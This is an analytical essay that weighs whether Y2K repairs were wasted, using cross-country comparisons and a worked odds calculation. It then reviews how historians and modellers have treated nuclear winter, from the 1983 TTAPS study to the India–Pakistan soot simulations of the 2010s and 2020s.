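Anderson had noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, did nothing. Both groups could not be right. Even within England, his local water company was spending about £30 million and a similar company in the north about one percent of that. In July 1998 he gave his university rough odds of 5 percent for serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than two days, and 15 percent for something milder. He gave 60 percent to indirect harm from failures overseas and 20 percent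 to no measurable damage to the economy.

Then the university examined its own systems. It had over a hundred departments and institutes and about thirty colleges, whose staff treated patients, ran particle accelerators and provided students with rooms and meals. Each department listed its equipment and either tested it or asked the supplier. Most of it was fine. Most of the faulty items only needed someone to reset the date by hand in January, and others would print a wrong date that their users didn't care about. Suppliers sent patches for all the expensive equipment. The university had to replace what was left, including some radiation counters, three intruder alarms and two systems that controlled entry to buildings. Anderson found nothing in this last group that would have caused a catastrophe if ignored until the New Year, since somebody could, for example, replace a failed electronic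 lock with a metal one in half an hour.

The most worrying case was a central accounting system whose replacement ran late. Even here the departments could run two copies of the old program for a while, one for each year's orders, or write cheques by hand. Anderson concluded that most of the effort had been wasted and that a small-business owner who was doing nothing was acting quite rationally. (In 1996 the bug had helped persuade him to buy a secluded country house with a well. By December 1999 the well had broken and he hadn't got round to fixing it.)

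He had another reason to doubt that firms would collapse without their computers. In the early 1990s an IRA bomb in the City of London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms, and some banks lost access to their data for days, yet nobody reported a firm going out of business. This is useful evidence of how well people cope, but it is less reassuring about Y2K. The bomb struck one district while engineers and suppliers elsewhere carried on as usual, whereas people feared Y2K might strike everywhere at once.

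Anderson's forecast was much more accurate than most, but still too gloomy. He expected some major industrial plants to fail, and would not have been surprised to see a big company collapse. His survey also takes the suppliers' patches for granted. It is good evidence that customers wasted a lot of time writing to manufacturers and getting evasive letters back, but not of what would have happened if the manufacturers had done nothing. He also kept worrying about banks and other owners of large central systems, because he knew from experience how long such systems take to change.

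### How the repairers answered

The most obvious reply from defenders of the repairs was that poorer countries had fewer computers to go wrong. *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, a *Slate* explainer from early 2000, gives the example of Paraguay, where people still ran the water and electricity largely by hand. Quiggin accepts this argument for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that, on the usual account of the bug, less advanced countries that still relied on old mainframes should have had the worst trouble.

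The International Y2K Cooperation Center produced the best figures, but they give little support to its side. Its spending index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The index already adjusts for the number of systems, so a shortage of computers can't explain most of the 160-to-1 gap. The Center's staff suggested that countries more dependent on computers had spent proportionately more, that some spending was less visible, and that late starters had paid lower prices.

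Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, explained Italy differently. He wrote in March 2000 that the Italian and Spanish governments had merely been less public about their work, and that large companies there had not ignored a problem they saw as global. This may well be true, but his own group had warned travellers away from Italy four months earlier, so he seems to have inferred Italy's readiness from the outcome. If he is right, Italy is a poor example of a country that did nothing, though it still illustrates fairly well Quiggin's policy of repairing critical systems and leaving the rest until something broke.

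The strongest objection to this comparison is that repairs were shared. An article in The Conversation argues that software makers issued their patches worldwide, so people who prepared protected those who didn't. Late starters also benefited from falling costs. In 1996 experts estimated that repairing business software cost one to two dollars per line of code and expected the price to pass four dollars by 1998, but automated tools cut it to a few pennies. By then, early starters had searched power plants and telephone systems for chips that used dates and found that serious risks were rare, so nobody else needed to repeat the search.

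The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the Meteorological Office spent more than £1 million replacing faulty weather equipment abroad, and that a number of countries which ignored the Office's advice had failures at the rollover. Few comparisons favour those who made repairs, and this one would be stronger evidence if the government had named the countries and described what failed.

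Quiggin has two answers to the argument that unprepared countries avoided trouble by borrowing knowledge from those that prepared. First, if safety required checking vast numbers of individual devices, as the experts had said, borrowed knowledge could not have replaced the checking. Second, if borrowing did work, Australia should have borrowed too. The second answer is good advice for Australia, but not every country could follow it, because somebody has to write a patch before anyone else can use it.

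Patches also protect only the people who install them, and the senators list some American businesses that did not. Merchants who skipped a free update to their payment software charged customers twice, and a small trucking firm in Portland could not get at its accounts. The danger in ordinary business software was therefore real, but these firms suffered only a nuisance, which suggests that shared patches were not the only reason small firms avoided ruin.

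Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, thought the unprepared had suffered more than people knew. Deseret News reported that he told the Senate many people overseas were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. His committee found that 15 percent of small businesses in France had reported malfunctions, and that an Italian court system had accidentally erased all its data for 1999. These cases make "few, if any" look too low. But a country could not have hidden a national blackout, so the unreported failures can't have included a disaster of the kind people had feared.

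President Clinton's Y2K council had explained why small firms weren't reporting problems by saying that businesses don't report problems they fix quickly. It noted that over 70 percent of companies had already had date failures before 2000, almost all without the public noticing. Quiggin uses this reply to support his own argument, saying it obviously implies that most small businesses had successfully fixed on failure. Fixing on failure works for a system that stops, but not for one like PathLAN, the hospital program whose wrong results looked normal.

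The last reply is that small systems differ from large old ones. BankersOnline's *Small Businesses Are Y2K Vulnerable* cites a survey in which nine out of ten small American firms said their most critical software was less than two years old. Guenier adds that a small firm can write its invoices by hand while it repairs the computer. Quiggin has no good answer to this, but he doesn't really need one, since it supports his advice to small firms. Still, we can learn very little about a bank that runs on decades-old custom code from the many small firms that had little trouble.

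There is little evidence about large systems that people left unrepaired. The *Slate* explainer mentions an American state that deliberately left three computers unrepaired, all of which shut down on 1 January, but it identifies neither the state nor the machines. Britain's tax authority spent £30 million on repairs, and the UK Government estimated that a failure of its main collection systems could have cost up to ten times as much. At that upper estimate, the repairs were worth doing if they removed more than a one-in-ten chance of failure. The government was defending its own spending, but a risk that high is plausible for old software that constantly calculates with dates.

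### What a quiet New Year is worth

Guenier compared the unprepared to someone with no fire insurance whose house happens not to burn down. They were lucky, he wrote, and the people who had paid for insurance had no reason to regret it. One unburnt house is no evidence against insurance, but an insurer could learn a good deal about how often houses burn from a million of them, unless something had been protecting them all.

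A small calculation shows how much depends on that protection. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that the hazard was either large, so that it would have caused serious disruption in most countries that left their systems alone, or small. Somebody who has no idea which starts from even odds, one to one. The news of a quiet New Year then changes the odds by a simple rule:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of quiet if the hazard was small ÷ chance of quiet if it was large)

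If the hazard was small, almost any country would have had a quiet New Year, with a probability of, say, 99 percent. If it was large, the chance of a quiet New Year depended on repairs. That chance was, say, 90 percent for a country that repaired its systems well, 60 percent for one that did nothing itself but received other people's patches, and 10 percent for one that did nothing and got no help.

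| Where the New Year was quiet | Chance of quiet if the hazard was large | Chance of quiet if it was small | Odds afterwards, small to large | Probability that the hazard was small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared country | 90% | 99% | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| Unprepared country, no outside help | 10% | 99% | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| Unprepared country, shared patches | 60% | 99% | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |

Quiet in the prepared country raises the probability only from 50 to 52 percent, so Americans could learn little from their own uneventful January. Quiet in the unprepared country raises it to 91 percent, which is the intuition behind Quiggin's argument. With shared patches, the figure drops to 62 percent. The two sides can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about the hazard, because one puts the figure in the second column at about 10 percent and the other at about 60.

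Quiggin could reply that many countries were unprepared. If ten of them were quiet, and each was a separate piece of evidence, the factor of 1.65 would apply ten times and the odds would reach about 150 to 1. But the countries were not separate pieces of evidence. If manufacturers' patches protected Italy, the same patches probably protected Bulgaria too. In the extreme case where the patches worked either everywhere or nowhere, the other nine countries add nothing and the odds stay at 1.65 to 1. The true odds are somewhere between these two figures, but nobody has measured where.

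The calculation concerns the size of the hazard and does not settle whether people wasted money. If the patches did protect everyone, the manufacturers' work was worth a great deal, but much of what their customers did, including the letters and questionnaires, was still unnecessary. Repairers who use shared patches to explain why Italy had so little trouble therefore give up part of their defence of the spending at home.

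Treating the hazard as one thing is also too crude. Separate calculations for embedded chips, small firms' software, and the central systems of banks and governments would be better. Many owners in the first two groups were unprepared. Almost every large bank in a rich country did something to prepare, so the middle row of the table has no real cases for banks.

### Twenty-five years later

Quiggin returned to the subject a quarter of a century after the rollover, in the blog post *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?* He found that "no one much has changed their mind". The people who did the repairs still consider them a great success. The sceptics, known at the time as Pollyannas, still complain that nobody has seriously evaluated the work, and the public is confused. Quiggin was a Pollyanna himself and argued the case in newspaper articles in 1999, so he has as much of a reputation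 at stake as the repairers do. His memory may also have shifted slightly in his favour. In 2005 he presented the success of fix on failure among small firms as his own inference from the words of Clinton's council, but in the blog post he presents it as the council's conclusion.

Several people who had worked on the repairs objected in comments under the post, and Quiggin's replies were more conciliatory than his article. He granted that Y2K was a big deal for programmers in large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, and that their work had succeeded. In 1999 he had sat on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports and working papers, and it received official advice to check even its microwave ovens. He still thought the effort was massive overkill for an organisation like that.

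Each side is largely right about the systems it knew best. The repairers are right about large, old programs that calculate with dates, such as those that run bank accounts, taxes, pensions and payrolls. The comparison with unprepared countries and small firms hardly applies to these programs, and a long failure in them would have hurt many people at once. Quiggin and Anderson are right about most embedded chips, office equipment, and small firms that had recent software and could work on paper for a week.

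They still disagree about the less critical software of large organisations. A commenter on Quiggin's earlier post, *An echo of Y2K* (2009), wrote that the one part of his organisation that refused to cooperate with the repairs collapsed on New Year's Day, with several days of serious consequences. Under the later post, another commenter raised the cost of cleaning up miscalculated capital gains taxes. Quiggin replied that such calculations go wrong all the time and that people mostly fix them afterwards. An engineer who had worked on medical laboratory systems pointed out that blood samples spoil while a laboratory waits for its computers, and that the backlog then grows. Whether fix on failure would have worked probably depends on details such as how soon someone would notice the error and what would spoil in the meantime. The Australian government's 17-page final report on its programme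 contained no cost-benefit analysis, and Quiggin found nothing better elsewhere, so nobody knows how much of the money went to systems that could have waited.

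## Nuclear winter in histories of the 1980s controversy

Historians cannot assess the nuclear winter warnings by comparing prepared countries with unprepared ones, so they have mostly left the climate science to modellers and studied who took up the theory in the 1980s, who attacked it, and what both groups wanted.

### From ozone to smoke

Crutzen and Birks found the smoke while working on something else. In 1982 the editors of *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal, were planning a special issue on nuclear war and asked Crutzen to cover the atmosphere. The obvious subject was ozone. His doctoral work had shown how nitrogen oxides regulate the ozone layer, and nuclear explosions produce a lot of nitrogen oxides. But the threat to ozone had largely gone by then, as Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, explains, because the superpowers were replacing the huge bombs of the 1950s with larger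 numbers of smaller ones, which would not lift the gases as high. The two chemists' model confirmed this. Then they happened to think about the smoke from the fires, and added some quick calculations about it to their paper. (Crutzen had recently been in Brazil collecting smoke from burning forests, according to the historian Spencer Weart in the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022).)

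The TTAPS group's work on nuclear winter grew out of earlier research on atmospheric dust. Pollack and Toon had studied how a giant dust storm cooled Mars. Turco had been working on Luis and Walter Alvarez's 1980 proposal that dust from an asteroid impact wiped out the dinosaurs. The physics of nuclear winter is similar. Dark smoke high in the air absorbs sunlight but lets much of the ground's infrared heat escape to space, so the ground cools.

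TTAPS estimated the smoke by multiplying the area that the bombs set on fire, the fuel per unit of area, the share of that fuel that burned, and the share of the burned fuel that became smoke. The main scenario produced 225 million tons. TTAPS then used a one-dimensional model, in which conditions vary only with altitude, and assumed a cloud that covered the whole Northern Hemisphere evenly from the start.

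Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile article that nevertheless calls the study brilliant, explains why these shortcuts exaggerated the cold. Real smoke would be patchy, and the gaps would let in a great deal of sunlight. Rain would wash out some of the smoke. The oceans would also warm the land, though TTAPS had mentioned this themselves. Martin thinks most readers missed their comment because they looked at the tables and the abstract, which emphasised the extreme results for land.

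In the most startling TTAPS scenario, a war of only 100 megatons, a fiftieth of the main case, caused two months of subfreezing temperatures. The small war had such a large effect because all 1,000 of its bombs fell on cities, compared with roughly 2,000 that hit cities in the main case, and because TTAPS assumed twice as much fuel in the smaller war. But many people took the result to mean that any war of 100 megatons would bring on nuclear winter. Sagan used it to argue that the threshold for nuclear winter lay somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads, and that the world's arsenals had to shrink below it. Later researchers qualified the idea of a sharp threshold or gave it up.

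### The autumn of 1983

Specialists saw the results well before the public did. TTAPS circulated a long report in March 1983, and scientists discussed the work at a review meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April. In August, a group at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, finished an internal study of a similar war. The group calculated that average land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere could fall by 5 to 10 °C, and by up to 30 °C deep inside the continents. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), which reprints a briefing from the National Security Archive, reports that the Livermore group stressed how much they didn't know but broadly agreed with TTAPS.

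The publicity had also started in April, when the organisers of a conference in Washington hired a public relations firm for a campaign that eventually cost $100,000. Sagan's article appeared on 30 October in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with a circulation of more than 10 million (Martin says 30 million). The conference opened the next day, Halloween. Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* describes Sagan telling the audience he wished he had only a ghost story for them. The head of the public relations firm later said that the American invasion of Grenada, a few days earlier, had helped. Restrictions on covering the fighting left reporters with little to write about, and nuclear winter filled the space. *Science* published the TTAPS paper on 23 December, almost eight weeks after *Parade*.

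### Nuclear autumn

In March 1984, Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, published a simulation in *Nature* that included winds, which the original one-dimensional model lacked. Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt* gives their predicted cooling as 10 to 20 °C, compared with 35 °C in the original estimate. In the same issue of *Nature*, the editor, John Maddox, warned that people who wanted to prevent nuclear war could weaken their case with disputable predictions.

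In the summer of 1986, Thompson and Schneider went further, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had set out his threshold, that the likely effects were closer to a "nuclear autumn". Critics welcomed the phrase as a retreat. Thompson and Schneider resisted that reading with reason, because a cooling of this size could still ruin harvests.

Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, attacked the theory the same year in *The National Interest*, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed a version of his article. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) reprints part of the text, in which Seitz dismisses nuclear winter along with the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". He had technical objections, but his main charge was political. He wrote that supporters of the peace movement had advertised a conjecture as fact and avoided peer review. He also quoted eminent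 physicists who seemed to despise the theory.

The TTAPS scientists defended their peer review and then attacked Seitz. Turco described him as a stock investment consultant who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed scientific paper. Martin checked and found that Seitz had a faculty appointment at Harvard at the time and had published such work.

Martin also wrote to the physicists whom Seitz had quoted. Freeman Dyson, whom Seitz quoted as calling the study atrocious, didn't believe he had said it but couldn't prove he hadn't. Richard Feynman couldn't remember. Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called nuclear winter humbug. Victor Weisskopf, whom Seitz quoted as calling the science terrible, thought he might have said "unreliable", and still considered that the right word. TTAPS had told the *Wall Street Journal* that Weisskopf forcefully denied the quotation.

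The last case is the most instructive, because a historian who had only the newspaper exchange would have had to choose between two misleading accounts. Seitz, citing Kosta Tsipis of MIT, reported that a Soviet scientist had told the modellers they were playing with toys. TTAPS replied in a letter that nobody had said this and that Tsipis denied the whole story. Tsipis wrote in a memo that the Soviet scientist had criticised the one-dimensional model, but that Seitz had applied the remark to better ones. Seitz told Martin that he had not confused the models. Tsipis and Sagan had agreed on a simplified denial because they thought newspaper readers wouldn't follow the distinction, and the letter simplified it further.

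### Why interest faded

By the end of the decade few people were still arguing about nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science and politics. But publications in their own count had already dropped to one or two a year by 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall fell. They counted only the works they reviewed, so this is a rough guide. The end of the Cold War can explain why research stopped almost completely in the 1990s, but not the earlier and larger drop.

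Refutation doesn't explain the drop either, since better models in the early 1990s still gave average cooling over land of 10 to 20 °C. The American government had not rejected the theory. According to a National Security Archive page (2022), the Defense Nuclear Agency was briefing officials on "atmospheric trauma" in February 1984, and an interagency study in 1988 predicted severe disruption of food supplies. At a hearing in March 1985, Sagan complained that the Pentagon had used its review of the science to justify its policies rather than reconsider them. He said he would have given the review a D as a student paper, or at best a C minus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*. There was less to argue about once both sides accepted that the effect was possible and neither would change its policy because of it.

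### How the histories explain it

Martin, at the University of Wollongong in Australia, wrote during the dispute and declined to say who was right. He comes closest to the rule of symmetry. He argues that the peace movement helped make nuclear winter a research priority. He also shows that people on both sides had kept their general outlook from earlier disputes. Ehrlich, who had written *The Population Bomb*, was the lead author of a companion paper to TTAPS that raised the possibility of human extinction. Maddox had long criticised prophets of environmental doom.

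Martin's best explanation is that the two sides were trying to prove different things. TTAPS and Ehrlich thought their job was to show that the worst cases could happen. Their critics wanted to know what was most likely, and expected the proponents to show with high certainty that nuclear winter would occur. Each side could accuse the other of bias while behaving reasonably by its own standard.

He is not entirely neutral. He says that TTAPS and Ehrlich emphasised worst cases, which he could not know without some idea of a realistic case. For example, he points out that Ehrlich's paper ignored places like Tasmania, an island in the milder Southern Hemisphere with hydroelectric power and plenty of sheep. This is a good objection to the claim about extinction, but it is a scientific one. His larger argument doesn't depend on whether nuclear winter is true, and he adds that using the theory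 as a political tool would not make the cold any less real.

Lawrence Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, the fullest account of the American debate, describes the rise and fall of nuclear winter. In a summary of the book, Badash (2009) says that the Reagan administration came to accept the effect as real but claimed that its arms build-up would prevent a nuclear war. Budget cuts then reduced the research, and burning oil wells in Kuwait did not produce a full nuclear winter. Badash doesn't judge people by their employer. He describes NASA officials warning their scientists not to talk about nuclear war, but he also says that the Defense Department funded much of the research "quietly and with integrity".

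In *The Long Cold Nuclear Winter*, Badash's former student Jacob Hamblin sees in Badash's book a commitment to both scientific objectivity and moral principle. Both commitments affect the story Badash tells. He ends his summary by asking when governments should act on scientific advice, which is a pressing question if the advice was sound. Badash considered nuclear winter plausible, and Knoblauch (2014) reports that he concluded it did little to shape policy. If the climatic effect turned out to be small, most of the same events would tell a story about officials who were right to wait.

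Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway rely more on the science. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), they treat the attack on nuclear winter as part of a campaign that began with the tobacco industry and continued with climate change. Their account of nuclear winter focuses on the physicists, among them Robert Jastrow, who founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend Reagan's missile shield. The institute pressed journalists to balance criticism of the shield with favourable views, and later used the same method against climate science.

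This account is asymmetrical because it explains the critics by their politics and the believers mostly by their evidence. That may be justified if the critics were arguing in bad faith, and there is some evidence that Edward Teller, Livermore's founder and a promoter of the shield, was. The Portside briefing says that the TTAPS findings surprised him and that he looked for ways to refute or weaken them. Even so, he wrote that nobody had excluded the possibility of nuclear winter. The explanation works less well for Maddox, or for Thompson and Schneider, who found milder effects with better models. Oreskes and Conway's argument depends on most of the doubt having been unwarranted, even if the original temperature estimates were wrong. That is hard to show for a question that the US National Academies still found too uncertain to answer in 2025.

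Other writers focus on how the episode affected climate science more than on who won. The historian Matthias Dörries (2011) connects nuclear winter with research on global climate change and traces official interest in the effect of bombs on the weather to secret studies of the 1950s and 1960s. Jill Lepore made the connection for a general audience in a *New Yorker* essay, *The Autumn of the Atom* (2017). According to its subtitle, arguments about nuclear weapons shaped the debate over climate change. In *A Note about Sources*, she lists Badash, Dörries, and Oreskes and Conway for the history of the theory, so her agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

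Hulme's *My 1985 'Climate Book of the Year'* summarises a more specific claim by Joshua Howe, who thinks the controversy helped to create the alliance between American climate scientists, environmentalists and Democrats, and gave computer climate models more public influence. Howe could be right even if the prediction of nuclear winter was wrong. The risk in this approach is hindsight, because a reader who knows about the later fight over global warming can easily find its beginnings everywhere in the 1984 debate, even though most people in it were arguing about missiles.

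Paul Rubinson writes mainly about protest. His dissertation, *Containing science*, compares how American scientists opposed nuclear weapons, from Sagan's public appeals to Hans Bethe's work inside the government. His later article in *Cold War History* (2014) adds the Soviet side. The Soviet government officially treated nuclear winter as proven and used it to criticise American plans for a limited nuclear war. It objected when Vladimir Brodsky and the Moscow Trust Group, an independent peace group, used the theory against Soviet policy. The authorities put Brodsky on trial for "aggravated hooliganism".

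Rubinson can tell this story without deciding how cold it would get, since a theory can be useful to dissidents whether or not it is right. He needs more evidence for his suggestion that nuclear winter was one of the causes of the end of the Cold War. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that Gorbachev mentioned Sagan to Reagan in 1988 as a major influence. But praise for an American scientist in a meeting with an American president is weak evidence of why Gorbachev cut weapons. The Soviet economy was also in trouble, and Knoblauch says only that the theory may have given Gorbachev more reasons.

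Andrew Ross has explained the controversy in two ways. In *An Icy Feud in Planetary Science* (2022) he explains both Sagan's and Teller's positions by what each thought science was for. Sagan put civilisation as a whole first, while Teller put the nation and its technological lead first. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) he argues that scientists at the weapons laboratories have doubted nuclear winter because their institutions benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy. He says that neither side was politically neutral, but he criticises the laboratories much more. The Livermore study of August 1983 does not fit this later argument well, because scientists at the laboratory he has in mind had broadly agreed with TTAPS before the public heard of the theory. Teller's politics explain his reaction better than his employer does.

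### What Sagan's timing is evidence of

Most of these writers mention that Sagan published in *Parade* before *Science* had printed the paper, but they draw very different conclusions from this. The writer in *Reason* sees a political purpose in the early publication and compares it to manipulating the stock market. Seitz's charge that TTAPS had avoided peer review also suggests a political purpose.

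The dates support this only in part. Specialists had been reading the report since March, and *Science* had accepted the paper, according to *Smithsonian* magazine. Michael MacCracken, one of the Livermore scientists, told Martin that comments on the draft had led TTAPS to correct a twofold error in the density of the smoke. The correction would have made the effects worse, but TTAPS also halved the size of the war in the main scenario, so the predicted cold stayed the same. They may have done this out of caution or to keep a familiar result. Either way, other scientists had checked the work, and the early publicity is evidence about what Sagan wanted rather than about whether the smoke would block the sun.

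Martin uses the same weeks to show how scientists separate science from politics in public. The organisers of the Washington conference had ruled out discussion of policy. When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked whether a successful first strike would be suicidal, Sagan said this was a policy question he didn't want to discuss at length. Nader rephrased it, and Sagan answered that "Nation A" would probably destroy itself by attacking "Nation B", even if B never fired back. The organisers wanted the authority of science for a message that plainly concerned American and Soviet weapons. Martin considers this ordinary behaviour in a dispute, and thinks the proponents would have lost authority by admitting it.

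Accounts that focus on the people involved explain the timing by Sagan's fame and the harm it did him. Rubinson complains that two of Sagan's biographers passed over the campaign as an embarrassment. Smithsonian magazine, drawing partly on a biography by Keay Davidson, is more sympathetic. It reports that the director of the NASA centre where three of the TTAPS scientists worked feared antagonising the Reagan administration, and that Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, whose father was a close friend of Sagan's, says that Sagan contributed little of the science and that the group needed his public standing. The Independent Institute instead calls him the main author and driving force. On Grinspoon's account, Sagan was the spokesman for colleagues who could not safely speak for themselves, while on the institute's he was promoting his own result.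 Letters between the five TTAPS scientists from the summer of 1983 would be better evidence than either account, because Grinspoon was close to the people involved and the institute is hostile to the theory.

Oreskes and Conway focus more on what happened next. They write that supporters of the missile shield decided to attack the messenger, first Sagan and then science in general. In their account, Sagan's celebrity gave opponents a convenient target. Weart says the scientists did the work mainly for the public and announced it explicitly to promote arms control, and he doesn't treat the publicity as a lapse.

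Rubinson's criticism is almost the opposite of Reason's. He thinks Sagan spent too much time on scientists and officials and too little on the public. Knoblauch objects that Sagan toured colleges, oversaw television material and warned tens of millions of viewers in the discussion that followed *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. This evidence shows that Sagan reached many people, but not whether he changed their minds. Martin doubted that he had persuaded many, because most people already believed that a nuclear war would kill nearly everyone.

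## New simulations of nuclear winter and what they do to older histories

In 2007, after more than a decade in which hardly anyone published on nuclear winter, Owen Toon and Richard Turco of the TTAPS group returned to the subject with the climatologist Alan Robock and others. They asked what would follow a war in which India and Pakistan each exploded fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. The bombs would total 1.5 megatons, compared with 100 megatons in the war scenario that had startled readers of the TTAPS paper.

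*Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (Toon, Turco and colleagues, 2007) estimated how much soot such wars would produce. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) put that soot into a modern climate model. In the simulation, the land cooled by one to two degrees Celsius for years, and precipitation fell by about a tenth. This was much milder than the minus 20 °C simulated in 1983, but it lasted longer, because the soot in the new model absorbed sunlight, warmed the air around it and rose into the upper stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. An anonymous referee wrote in an *Interactive comment on “Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts”* (2007) that this rise "completely governs the result".

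### From the targets to the harvest

A forecast of nuclear winter is a chain of estimates. Modellers choose the targets and estimate how much soot the fires send above the weather before rain washes it out. A climate model calculates how long the soot stays up and how far the ground cools, and a crop model converts the cooling into lost food. The soot estimate is still a product, as it was for TTAPS:

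soot aloft = bombs × area burned per bomb × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel burned × soot per ton burned × share that escapes the rain

Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, gives most of the published values. Toon's group assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and that rain would remove 20 percent of the soot. For the fifty leading urban targets they estimated between 12.6 and 94.5 grams of fuel per square centimetre. With 30 grams, which is 300,000 tons per square kilometre, and 1.6 percent of all the fuel ending up as soot, the product is

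100 × 13 × 300,000 × 0.016 × 0.8 ≈ 5 million tons

The 30 grams is a round number within the published range. The 1.6 percent, which combines the share burned with the soot per ton, is simply the value that brings the total to the group's estimate of 5 million tons. The table changes one factor at a time.

| Change | Soot aloft, million tons |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| Fuel at the top of the range, 94.5 grams | 15.7 |
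| Fuel at the bottom of the range, 12.6 grams | 2.1 |
| Fuel as in an American suburb, 0.91 grams | 0.15 |
| Rain removes 78 percent | 1.4 |

The suburb and the heavier rain both come from a rival study at the Los Alamos National Laboratory. Either one would remove most of the soot.

Fuel estimates have the widest range in the table, and the data behind them are poor. Physics Today's *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* estimates that cities in rich countries contain 11 tons of burnable material per resident, plus 8,000 tons per square kilometre. Toon's group halved such estimates for India and Pakistan. Even for Hamburg, which burned in 1943, estimates differ widely. One team that simulated the fire used about 2.6 grams of fuel per square centimetre, according to *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020), while Toon's group put the wood alone at 12 to 47 grams.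 The gap may be partly because one figure covers a block of buildings and the other a whole district.

Fuel also affects what kind of fire develops. In a firestorm, many fires merge into a single column that draws in wind from all sides and carries smoke very high. Experience from the Second World War suggests that a firestorm needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre and light winds. Of the two cities attacked with atomic bombs, Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not, probably because of its uneven ground.

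### Two weapons laboratories

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos (2018) simulated the same war. Earlier modellers had assumed how high the smoke would rise, but Reisner's team calculated it by modelling the fireball and the spread of the fire before simulating the climate. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tons of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed it. None of the runs produced a nuclear winter, and the small effect on global temperature was indistinguishable from normal variation after five years.

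Reisner's team also ran a simulation with 5 million tons of soot placed between 9 and 13 kilometres up. Their results were much the same as those in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014), which started from almost the same soot in the same climate model. That paper reported cooling of 1.1 °C in the first year and 1.6 °C after five years, with growing seasons up to 40 days shorter. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about what soot does once it is high in the air, but disagree about the fire that would put it there.

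The two studies disagree about how much soot the fires make, even though their totals, 3.7 and 5 million tons, are close. Reisner's team burned much less fuel in its simulation but counted all the fuel's carbon as soot, and later said that this overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. Corrected, the team's total would be between 0.04 and 0.4 million tons.

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in 2019 that the simulated fire burned a suburb of Atlanta with too little fuel for a firestorm. They also objected that the air was dry and that the simulation stopped after 40 minutes, although the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours. According to Hess, the team chose Atlanta because it had data on the city's buildings and vegetation, and because its members, as employees of a weapons laboratory, were reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. That reluctance helped to set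 the number to which the calculation was most sensitive.

In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner and colleagues accepted that their simulation had not produced a firestorm and that the effect of moisture needed more research. They argued that a firestorm was unlikely anyway in Indian and Pakistani cities, where concrete buildings would collapse into rubble and smother the flames. When they reran the simulation with four times the fuel, it produced only about twice the soot, and 72 times the fuel produced about six times the soot, because the fire ran short of oxygen. If they are right, the product above overestimates the soot from very dense cities, because its factors are not independent. But their model had no clouds, so the new runs could not show how high a real firestorm would carry its smoke.

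The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then did its own study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020), which simulated single fire plumes with a weather model and fed the soot into a climate model. Scouras and colleagues report that the smoke rose higher than in earlier studies, and that the effect on climate was larger than Los Alamos had found but shorter than Mills had found. According to ZME Science, fires in dense cities lowered global temperature by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect. Livermore's results therefore suggest that the dispute is more about what the buildings contain than about competing theories.

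The new simulations also make it harder to accept Ross's explanation that weapons scientists' doubts came from the interests of their laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore do the same kind of work for the same department, but they reached different answers.

### Moist air and a flight log

Only a simulation can test the whole chain of events, but researchers can test some steps separately, and since 2018 most of the evidence from those tests has supported the simulations in which smoke rises higher.

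When water vapour condenses in a rising plume, it releases heat, which pushes the plume higher. Tarshish and Romps (2022), in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, calculated that a dry plume would have to start at least 60 °C warmer than the surrounding air to reach the stratosphere. In their simulations, dry firestorm plumes had at most half that excess, while moist ones reached the stratosphere. Reisner's simplification of using dry air therefore mattered. But moisture also makes rain, and Reisner's team had replied to Robock that rain might remove more than the 20 percent of soot that Mills assumed. The 2022 result is much better evidence of how high the plumes rise than of how much soot remains in them.

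Wildfires are only a rough comparison, since forests differ from cities, but they show how models have erred on real fires. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 rose as high as 16 kilometres, and existing models consistently underestimated its height, according to IMKTRO's *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*.

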